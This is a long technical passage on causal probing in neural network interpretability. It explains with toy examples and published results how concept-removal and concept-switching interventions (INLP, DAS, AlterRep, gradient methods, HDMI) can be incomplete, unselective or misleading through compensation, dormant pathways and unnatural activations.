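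Instead of using a probe, DAS searches for directions that have the right effect, but more than one direction may have it. Suppose the base is (3, 1) and the source is (−3, −1). Replacing the base's component along (0, 1) with the source's gives (3, −1), and doing the same along (3, 1) gives (−3, −1). Both produce the correct output of −1. If only the sign of the output counts, half of all directions in the plane score 100%, including (1, 1), which gives the activation (−1, −3).

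The (1, 0) probe also fails because the second coordinate still holds z after the removal. A researcher who concludes that the network does not use a concept assumes that **the intervention is complete**. INLP would remove the remaining copy too, so all three starting points would end at (0, 0) with an output of 0. But the researcher could then not tell which coordinate mattered. When INLP takes two rounds, the random control also removes both available directions and does the same damage.

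A researcher who attributes a change in output to the concept assumes that **the intervention is selective**. INLP violated this assumption in the example with h = (z + n, n), where it deleted the unrelated quantity n and made z look essential. Better removal methods reduce this risk. For example, SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE examined in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, also preserves the covariance between the activations and the main task's labels. Even so, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity in every method it tested.

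None of the three edited activations in the table occurs naturally, so causal probing also assumes that **the edited activation is realistic** enough for the later layers to process it as usual. This is especially doubtful for removal. Switching a subject from singular to plural corresponds to replacing "boy" with "boys", but *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* points out that no English noun corresponds to a subject whose number has been deleted.

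Switching can also move an activation far from the natural ones. AlterRep with the (0, 1) probe and α = 4 turns (3, 1) into (3, −4). If a gradient-based intervention with the (3, 1) probe has to move both coordinates equally, it crosses the probe's boundary at (0.5, −1.5), far from either natural activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem in methods that include DAS.

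The last assumption is that **the network does not compensate** for the edit. Suppose a later layer outputs the second coordinate, or a third of the first if the second is zero. On natural inputs, the network uses only the second coordinate. But when the researcher removes that coordinate, changing (3, 1) to (3, 0), the layer still outputs 1, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the network didn't use it. Something similar may happen in BERT, where Elazar and colleagues could often recover a property from later layers after removing it from an earlier one. Compensation, incomplete removal and a probe that reads the wrong direction all make a concept look less important than it is. Unselective edits and unrealistic activations can make an unused concept look important.

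## Does an intervention change only the intended concept?

Selective interventions are hard to achieve when concepts are correlated, as they usually are in real data.

### Why removal damages correlated concepts

Suppose a network predicts people's professions from short biographies, and a researcher wants to remove gender from its activations. If most of the nurses in the data are women, a probe for gender can improve its accuracy by also using signs of profession. Removing the probe's direction then also removes some information about profession.

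Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a gender probe can still use profession even if gender has its own coordinates in the activation and those coordinates alone classify every example correctly.

A linear probe can learn to use a second feature even when that feature doesn't improve its accuracy. If the probe can separate the classes perfectly, long training generally leads it to the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, and using a second feature can increase that margin.

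For example, let the activation be (p, g), where p is positive for profession A and negative for profession B, and g is positive for men and negative for women. The training data contain two men, at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two women, at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). Each profession has one man and one woman, so gender and profession are uncorrelated overall. A probe for gender that uses only g classifies all four people correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe with weights (1, 1) also classifies them correctly, and its margin of √2 is the largest possible. It gives profession as much weight as gender because the two people nearest the gender boundary, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), also differ in profession. Kumar and colleagues' proof requires gender and profession to be correlated only among the examples nearest the boundary.

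Suppose a network predicts profession from the sign of p and ignores gender. Projecting out the probe's direction changes (p, g) to ((p − g)/2, (g − p)/2). The second row of the table describes a person who was not in the training data.

| Person | Activation | Profession | After removal | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | (1, 1) | A | (0, 0) | Undecided |
| Man | (1, 3) | A | (−1, 1) | B |
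| Man | (−1, 3) | B | (−2, 2) | B |
| Woman | (1, −3) | A | (2, −2) | A |

The three people in profession A now get three different answers, entirely because of gender. The intervention was supposed to remove gender but has made the network depend on it. A new probe can still partly tell men from women along the remaining direction, so INLP would remove that direction too and leave every activation at (0, 0). A researcher using amnesic probing would see the network's accuracy collapse and conclude that the network had relied on gender.

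Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on sentence inference, sentiment, tweets and synthetic data. The more strongly the concept was correlated with the main task, the more task information INLP removed, until the classifier was guessing at random. When they applied INLP to a classifier that did not use the concept, it either made the classifier use the concept or made it less accurate at every level of correlation.

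Removing the mean difference instead of the probe's direction solves the problem in the four-person example, because the mean difference is (0, 4) and the projection deletes only g. But this depends on gender and profession being uncorrelated overall. If we add a man at (1, 3) and a woman at (−1, −3) to the data, profession A becomes mostly male, and the mean difference tilts about 8 degrees towards profession, which is still much less than the probe's 45 degrees.

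### When the right removal looks like a failure

Correlation also makes it hard to tell whether a removal has worked. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a language model that uses only two verbs, "go" always in the singular ("goes", 70% of the time) and "walk" always in the plural (30%). One coordinate of the activation encodes which verb comes next, and the other encodes whether it is singular or plural.

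To remove number, a researcher should delete the second coordinate and keep the first. But the first coordinate still reveals the number, because "walk" is always plural. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the verb carries

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

of information about number, which is all the information there is. A test that requires the remaining activation to reveal nothing about number would therefore reject the correct removal. The only way to pass is to delete both coordinates, including everything the model encodes about the choice of verb.

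Guerner and colleagues solve this by making the concept part of each activation, which lies in the proposed subspace, statistically independent of the remaining part, which is at right angles to it. They pair the remaining part from one text with the concept part from another text chosen at random. In the example, this gives the following probabilities.

| | "go" | "walk" |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | 0.49 | 0.21 |
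| Plural | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The plural now has a probability of 30% with either verb, so knowing the verb doesn't help predict number, and the correct removal passes the test. Guerner and colleagues impose independence between the two parts, though they don't believe it holds in real text. They do this so that any remaining link between a part and the concept must come from how the model uses that part, not from which words tend to occur together.

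They also measure the information using the model's own next-word probabilities for lists of singular and plural verbs, so they don't need to train a classifier. The drawback is that many of the recombined activations never occur naturally.

Guerner and colleagues define four criteria for a good split. Let C be the concept, X the next word, H the whole activation, H∥ the concept part and H⊥ the remaining part. I is the mutual information for natural activations, and I_q is the same quantity for recombined ones. Conditioning on C, written "| C", means comparing only words with the same value of the concept, such as two plural verbs.

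| Criterion | What it requires | Score (ideally 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The remaining part reveals nothing about the concept | 1 − I_q(C; H⊥) / I(C; H) |
| Encapsulation | The concept part reveals everything about the concept | I_q(C; H∥) / I(C; H) |
| Stability | The remaining part keeps all other information about the next word | I_q(X; H⊥ \| C) / I(X; H \| C) |
| Containment | The concept part holds no other information about the next word | 1 − I_q(X; H∥ \| C) / I(X; H \| C) |

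Searching directly for the subspace with the best scores would take too much computation, so the researchers used LEACE to find one direction for each concept and then scored that direction. They tested verb number in English and grammatical gender in French.

| | Number, GPT-2 | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
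| Stability | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Containment | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Stability can slightly exceed 1 because the score compares recombined activations with natural ones. For English number, removing the direction barely damaged other information but left 22 to 24% of the information about number in place. The direction held only about half of the information about number. Guerner and colleagues could not determine whether correlations had distorted the direction LEACE found or whether the models encode number nonlinearly. GPT-2's erasure score was 0.78, but only 0.69 when measured on natural activations, so correlations in natural activations made the removal look somewhat worse than it was.

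Guerner and colleagues also used the direction to switch grammatical number. They replaced the concept part of each activation with concept parts from singular or plural contexts, kept the rest, and checked whether the model preferred the verb form that matched the new value. It did so almost as often as it had originally preferred the correct form. A single direction can therefore control the choice of verb form even though it holds only half of the information about number. In French, the switch failed, and accuracy was even lower than after simply removing the direction. They attribute this to the French model, which is smaller than the English ones and had less training data.

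### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Most criticism of causal probing has concerned linear removal, often where someone can train a new classifier on the edited activations. Causal probing leaves the network frozen, so an edit should be judged by its effect on that network. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* measured that effect for six methods on BERT, GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models.

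The task was subject–verb agreement. In "the boy with the keys [locks/lock] the door", the correct verb depends on the grammatical number of "boy", not "keys". The intended concept was the subject's number, so a good intervention on "boy" should change that without changing the number of the noun just before the verb.

To check this, the experimenters trained a separate validation probe for each concept, using only unedited activations and none of the data used to train the intervention probes. They chose the validation probes' training sentences so that the two concepts were independent, which kept the probe for one from relying on the other. They left the concepts correlated in the intervention probes' training data because researchers often can't remove such a correlation in practice.

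Let P be the distribution that a validation probe assigns to a concept's values. The distance δ between two distributions is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For switching a value, completeness is

c = 1 − δ(P after the edit, all probability on the new value),

which is simply the probability that the probe assigns to the new value. For removing a concept with k values, the goal is for the probe to consider all values equally likely:

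c = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] × δ(P after the edit, equal probabilities).

Selectivity uses the validation probe for the other concept:

s = 1 − δ(P after the edit, P before the edit) / m,

where m is the largest distance that any edit could cause. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2cs / (c + s).

Suppose an edit is meant to make "boy" plural, and afterwards the first probe assigns 90% to plural, so completeness is 0.9. If the second probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 80% to 60%, the distance is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75 and reliability is about 0.82. The harmonic mean penalises an edit that does well on only one measure. Leaving an activation unchanged when it clearly encodes a singular subject gives perfect selectivity but a completeness near 0, so reliability is also near 0, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.5.

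INLP and RLACE remove the concept. RLACE searches for the projection that most reduces the accuracy of the best possible linear classifier. AlterRep uses linear probes to switch the concept's value. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, which come from research on fooling classifiers, switch it by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe. FGSM moves every number in the activation up or down by the same amount in a single step, PGD takes many smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. Each method has a strength setting, and the table gives its reliability in the last layer at the best setting.

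| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (removes) | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| RLACE (removes) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 | – | – |
| AlterRep (switches) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM (switches) | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PGD (switches) | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| AutoAttack (switches) | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.94 | – | – |

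For every method, stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective. The gradient-based methods had the best trade-off except in BERT, where AlterRep did much better. The exception matters for the older literature, much of which studied BERT.

The December 2025 version of *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* concludes that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones. The only exception is in layers 10 to 12 of BERT, where AlterRep, a linear method, is the most reliable. In the other four models, the gradient-based methods did better than all the linear ones in every layer. An earlier preprint had concluded that linear interventions are more reliable in late layers.

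The scores probably overstate how well the interventions would work on more strongly correlated concepts. In the test sentences that had a noun between subject and verb, that noun was singular about 86% of the time after a singular subject and about 71% of the time after a plural one. A probe for the subject's number therefore gained little from using the other noun's number. The study also tested only one task, with two values for each concept.

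### Why removal tends to score lower

In all five models, the best switching method was more reliable than the best removal method. However, one removal method, INLP, beat the switching method AlterRep in all three Pythia models. Both removal methods tended to be much more selective than complete, probably partly because their designers tried to minimise damage to other information, and partly because the methods remove only what a linear classifier can detect.

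Complete removal is also harder to achieve than a complete switch, because removal has to make the validation probe assign equal probability to every value, while a switch only has to push it far enough towards the new one. Suppose a method misses a copy of the concept that adds 2 to the probe's log odds in favour of the original value. If the method removes everything else, the log odds are 2, so the probe gives the original value a probability of 88% and completeness is only 0.24. If the method instead switches the value and contributes 6 in the other direction, the log odds are 4 in favour of the new value, so the probe gives the new value a probability of 98% and completeness is 0.98.

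The method missed the same copy both times, but the switch was strong enough to outweigh it. A high completeness score for a switch therefore doesn't mean that every copy of the concept has changed, or that a later layer which reads only the missed copy will respond.

### Are validation probes any better than other probes?

Like any probe, a validation probe may read a concept from a part of the activation that the network ignores. In the toy network from the first section, the activation is (3z, z) and the output is the second coordinate. A validation probe trained on both coordinates has weights in the direction (3, 1), so it relies mostly on the first, which the network ignores.

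| Intervention on (3, 1) | Activation | Validation probe's score | Measured completeness | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 10 | – | 1 |
| Flip the first coordinate | (−3, 1) | −8 | Nearly 1 | 1 |
| Flip the second coordinate | (3, −1) | 8 | Nearly 0 | −1 |

The intervention with nearly perfect completeness has no effect on the output, and the one that reverses the output appears to have failed. Training the validation probe on separate data would not help, because both coordinates predict z perfectly in any natural data.

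The experimenters addressed one version of this objection. Their validation probes were nonlinear, which might have favoured nonlinear interventions, so they repeated the comparison in BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes. The ranking of the methods was very similar, though AlterRep's lead in BERT's late layers shrank. Another bias could remain, because the gradient-based methods look for changes that fool one classifier, and such changes often fool others trained on similar data. A validation probe's prediction might therefore switch even if the network's own use of the concept would not.

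The effect on the model's output is some evidence against this. Before the edits, BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time. If an edit merely scrambled the activation, accuracy should fall to about 50%, since there were only two forms to choose from. At their strongest, the switching methods reduced accuracy to nearly zero, so BERT was consistently choosing the form that matched the new value. The gradient-based methods affected the output most at settings beyond the most reliable ones. At those settings, completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity had already fallen, so a researcher who chose the setting with the largest effect would choose a less selective intervention.

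Researchers cannot rely on the output alone to judge whether an intervention is valid. If they accept only interventions that change the output, the experiment cannot show that the model doesn't use the concept.

### Intervening without a probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid intervention probes altogether. Their method, called HDMI, uses the model's own scores for the next word. To switch the subject of "The key … on the table" from singular to plural, it changes the activation so as to increase

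logit("are") − logit("is").

At the last layer, the gradient of this difference is γ("are") − γ("is"), where γ is a word's vector in the unembedding matrix. HDMI adds this vector to the activation repeatedly, 30 times in the experiments. Park and colleagues used the same kind of word difference to define concept directions. A researcher only needs to name the two words, without training anything or labeling any examples.

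Subtracting the second logit is important. Suppose γ("are") is (1, 0) and γ("is") is (2, 0). Moving the activation along (1, 0) raises the logit of "is" twice as much as the logit of "are". In Llama-3-8B, leaving out the second logit reduced completeness from 0.94 to 0.74 and barely affected selectivity.

Khorasani and colleagues tested HDMI on the same subject–verb task, using validation probes to score it.

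| Method | Completeness, Llama-3-8B | Selectivity, Llama-3-8B | Reliability, Llama-3-8B | Reliability, Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

HDMI's improvement over AlterRep is in selectivity. HDMI also did well on most of the other grammatical tasks tested, but not all. In one test of sentences with a displaced phrase, its reliability in Llama-3-8B was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM.

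FGSM's low scores on the subject–verb task are surprising, since the earlier study found that its reliability was above 0.9 in every model except BERT. The two studies used different models and also tuned the methods differently. Khorasani and colleagues list three strengths for the gradient-based methods, from 0.5 to 10, while the earlier study tried 29, from 0.005 to 5. Some of HDMI's lead may therefore be due to poor tuning of the competing methods. The selectivity scores on the additional tasks are also not very informative. The concept to preserve in those tasks was the type of the most recent preposition, and in four of them every method scored exactly 1 in both models, which suggests that the test was too easy.

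HDMI removes the risk that a probe has found something the model does not use, but it can no longer test whether the model uses the concept. It pushes the activation directly towards "are", so the model becomes more likely to output "are" whether or not it normally uses the number of the subject to choose the verb. Khorasani and colleagues therefore judge the method only by its effect on the validation probes, so the doubts about those probes apply here too. HDMI is better suited to changing what a model does than to finding out how the model does it.

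### Networks that compensate

Even a complete and selective intervention can have little effect on the output if later layers compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named this behavior and studied it in a language model recalling facts. Each layer of a transformer adds a vector to a running total, and the model computes its logits from the final total. A layer's direct effect is how much its own vector adds to the logit of the correct word. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when we disable the layer and let the rest of the network run.

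If later layers behaved as before, disabling a layer would lower a word's logit by the amount that layer directly adds. McGrath and colleagues found that the two amounts often differed. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Some late layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely word also lowered it less. For example, suppose a layer directly adds 2 to a word's logit, and disabling it causes later layers to add 1.4 more than usual. The logit falls by only 0.6, so the experiment makes the layer look less than a third as important as it is.

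The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, which could otherwise have explained it by teaching the network to cope with missing parts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had seen something similar a year earlier in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they disabled the attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output, other heads that had contributed little did much of the copying instead.

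Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They disabled single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, and found that self-repair was common but usually restored only part of the lost effect. The amount restored varied widely from text to text, and later layers sometimes overcorrected.

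Part of the repair was a side effect of normalisation, which rescales the final activation to a standard size before the model computes its logits. Suppose the final activation is (3, 4) and the correct word's logit is the first coordinate after rescaling to length 1, which is 3/5 = 0.6. If a head contributed (1, 1), disabling it leaves (2, 3). The first coordinate falls by a third, but the logit falls by only 8%, to 2/√13, or about 0.55, even though no other part of the network has responded. Whenever removing a vector shortens the activation, rescaling increases the weight of everything that remains.

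These experiments disabled parts of a network rather than concepts, so they don't show how often networks compensate for the removal of a concept, but the same mechanisms could apply. Projecting out a direction also shortens the activation, and a later layer can often recover the concept from another position in the text, such as the subject itself. Intervening in the last layer, as in most of the reliability measurements above, leaves no later layers to compensate, but it can't show whether earlier layers used the concept.

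If removing a concept has no effect, the network may still use it, because the intervention may have missed a copy or later layers may have compensated for the removal. A researcher can check for a missed copy by training a new nonlinear probe on the edited activations. To check for compensation, the researcher can repeat the intervention while holding the outputs of later layers at their original values, except along the path under study. If the network's output changes only when those layers are held fixed, the network was using the concept and the later layers had compensated for its removal. But holding them fixed creates another combination of activations that the network never produces by itself.

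## Can an intervention succeed through a mechanism the network does not normally use?

An intervention can make a network look as if it doesn't use a concept when it does, because the intervention missed copies of the concept or other layers compensated for the change. It can also cause the opposite error by switching on a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive, which then produces exactly the output the researcher predicted.

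Two extra terms are enough to create a hidden pathway in the toy network from the first section. Its activation is still (3z, z), but its output is now

h₂ − 2·ReLU(h₂ − h₁ − 3) + 2·ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 3).

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The expressions in brackets are −5 and −1 at (3, 1), and −1 and −5 at (−3, −1). Both extra terms are therefore zero on every natural input, and the output is still the second coordinate.

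| Intervention | Activation | h₂ | Extra terms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flip the first coordinate | (−3, 1) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Flip the second coordinate | (3, −1) | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| Flip both | (−3, −1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Flipping the first coordinate now reverses the output, and flipping the second does nothing. A researcher would conclude that the network reads z from the first coordinate and ignores the second, which is the opposite of what it does on natural inputs. All four outputs equal one third of the first coordinate, so no combination of flips can distinguish this network from one that does use that coordinate.

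Removal gives the right answer here. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves the output at 1, and setting the second to zero changes it to 0. But a researcher could not have used distance from natural activations to tell which experiment to trust. The misleading activation (−3, 1) is 2 away from the nearest natural one, while (0, 1), which correctly shows that the first coordinate is not needed, is 3 away.

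### A direction made of two useless parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an interchange intervention can succeed through a mechanism the network does not normally use. Their example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden neurons, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron carries the input but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The output normally comes entirely from the third.

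With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third neuron from the source gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Copying only the first or only the second neuron leaves the output at 1. But copying the component along (1, 1, 0), which combines these two neurons, gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The two inputs differ by 4 in the first neuron. Because the direction gives the first two neurons equal weight, the intervention adds 2 to each. The change in the second neuron is then multiplied by 2 in the output, and the result is indistinguishable from a successful intervention on the third neuron.

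Transformers have plenty of room for such directions. Each layer has an MLP block, a small network that processes every position in the text separately. In GPT-2 Small, the block has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the model's running total, the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity therefore have no effect on later computation.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in the task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had studied, where GPT-2 should answer "Mary" because the sentence repeats "John". Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which position holds the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in that block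 and another in the residual stream after layer 8 that would each make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places.

The table gives the average fall in the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. A fall of 100% would make the two names equally likely, and a larger fall would make the wrong name more likely.

| What the experimenters copied | Fall in preference | Wrong name predicted |
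|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct answer, but copying only one direction of it nearly halved that preference. Most of this reduction disappeared when the experimenters removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output. The two parts of the direction had similar lengths, about 0.65 and 0.75. The theory predicts this, because the effect of copying a direction that combines a dormant direction with one that doesn't affect the output is proportional to cos α sin α, where α is its angle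 between the two. That product is largest when both contribute equally.

The test sentences used new names and templates, so overfitting does not explain the result. The direction also did not depend on anything the MLP had learned. The effect was even larger when Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. They argue that similar directions are likely wherever an MLP lies between two parts of a network that communicate through the residual stream.

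They recommend running DAS on the residual stream instead, because everything earlier layers compute at that position must pass through it. The direction they found there still worked after they removed its ignored part, and it had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly redirects the name-copying heads. But *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that this direction also has a larger effect than copying the whole activation. Passing these checks is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't show that the measured effect is the right size.

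### Changing facts that a layer does not store

Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for facts in GPT2-XL. They could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by copying one direction of an MLP activation from "The Colosseum is in". Copying the whole activation had a negligible effect, and so did copying the direction without its ignored part.

This helps to explain why ROME, a method for editing facts by changing the weights of one MLP, also works in layers that do not seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues found. ROME replaces the MLP's output matrix W with W + abᵀ, so for an activation h it adds (b·h)a to the output. Removing h's component along a suitable vector v has nearly the same effect, because it adds −(v·h)Wv to the output. For this to match ROME, Wv must point along a, and v·h must vary like −b·h. Adjusting the part of v that W maps to zero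 can meet the second condition without changing Wv.

The two interventions matched closely in layers 20 to 35. When the experimenters removed the ignored part of v, the score for switching the model to the new fact fell below 0.001, where 1 would mean complete certainty. Activating a dormant pathway is acceptable for a fact edit, which is supposed to change the model, but the edit's success doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact.

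### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers who developed DAS, disagree with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that these directions simply reflect how networks distribute information over neurons. Natural activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and there is no reason to expect those directions to avoid the ones that later layers ignore. A good representation will therefore usually have a part that later layers ignore.

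Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the third neuron in the network that outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which both sides accept as genuine. Moving along (0, −1, 2) does not change the output, because 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. The third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), can be split into a part that does not affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that intervening with the remainder alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the test used to expose illusions would reject the genuine direction.

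That number depends on keeping the remainder at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, gives an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes. But the illusory direction then passes too, because a network with one output uses only one direction, and both remainders point along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives an output of 2.6 and does better than the genuine one. Either way, the test can't distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

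The same toy network has two equally valid descriptions. Makelov and colleagues show that if the axes of the hidden layer are rotated, the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the input to the output, while one of the other two axes is ignored and the other is dormant. Calling (1, 1, 0) illusory therefore assumes that the individual neurons are the network's real parts. They respond that a comparable rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, even though attention heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs. Wu and colleagues consider it normal for neural networks to allow several valid descriptions.

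The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues treat a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as a null result, because GPT-2 solves over 90% of these problems. They add that roughly halving the logit difference can barely change the probability, for example from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 is usually much more confident than that. Its average logit difference of 3.3 corresponds to odds of 27 to 1, and reducing it by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. That is a substantial effect for one direction in one MLP, especially when several components share the signal.

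Their objection to the factual-recall experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that merely makes the model return the source's answer would pass this test but probably wouldn't work for other facts.

Whether the intervention is misleading depends largely on what the researcher claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful patch shows that something is sufficient to control the output, but not that it is necessary or the only mechanism. The MLP direction is a legitimate, if weak, way to control GPT-2, but its success is poor evidence that GPT-2 normally stores name positions in that MLP. The random-weights experiment is the strongest reason to doubt that it does.

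### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Makelov and colleagues' case is an example of a more general problem. Grant, Han and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that exchanging coordinates between natural activations will often produce unnatural ones. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre.

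Exchanging coordinates between points in a set always gives another point in the set only if the set already contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. A convex set meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. A ball, an ellipse or a tilted box always contains two points for which an exchange produces a point outside the set. The toy network's set of two natural activations fails the condition because it lacks (3, −1) and (−3, 1).

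Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods move activations in language models. They added mean differences to activations, replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and applied a version of DAS that learns the size of its subspace. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the edited activations would have to move to match the distribution of natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between comparable sets of natural activations.

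Such divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. Formally, a change v is in the behavioural null-space of a function ψ if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every activation x under consideration. Divergence can also be harmless if the intervention changes the size of a coordinate but later layers use only its sign. It is pernicious if it switches on a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in a context the researcher has not tested.

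In one of their examples, a network assigns an input to class A if any of three ReLU units is active. The units are

ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5), ReLU(h₂ − 0.5) and ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The natural activations in class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which turns on the first unit, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which turns on the second. The natural activations in class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which turn on none. Adding the mean difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), moves both class B activations into class A. The shifted (0, 0, 1, 1) turns on the first unit, as some natural class A inputs do. But (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which turns on only the third unit, and no natural input turns on that unit.

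Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited activation back onto the region between natural class A activations. This moves both edited activations to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are off and the switch to class A fails. The projection exposes the hidden pathway, but it also rules out the intervention that used a normal unit. The projected point is halfway between two natural class A activations, yet the network does not assign it to class A.

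A hidden unit can also have delayed effects. When Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class and a number describing the context, the network classified the same edited activation as A in some contexts and as C in others, including some where it would not classify any natural activation as C. Testing only contexts that produce A would miss this, and testing every possible context is infeasible.

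They also tried to prevent divergence with a penalty during DAS training. Suppose an intervention should leave one variable at value u and another at value w. The penalty compares the edited activation with the average h* of natural activations that have those values:

½‖h_new − h*‖² − ½cos(h_new, h*).

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding this penalty with a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, a version of the penalty restricted to the learned subspaces reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. It also helped alignments trained on one group of classes work on another. Across 30 trained alignments, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

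Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing all divergence makes hidden pathways less likely to matter but does not target them specifically. Reducing divergence can also remove the contrast an experiment needs. In the toy network, the only natural activation with z = −1 is (−3, −1), so the penalty favours changing both coordinates together. That avoids the hidden pathway, but the experiment then can't show which coordinate the output depends on.

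### Planting hidden pathways in language models

Nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real language model use hidden pathways, so it is hard to test a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. They carried out 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, which varied the model, task, layer and type of pathway.

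One task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet". The other was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". Each modified model had 24 planted units of the form

ReLU(u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP and u is a direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any of their prompts. The units therefore stayed at zero on all natural prompts and could turn on only when an intervention pushed x further along u.

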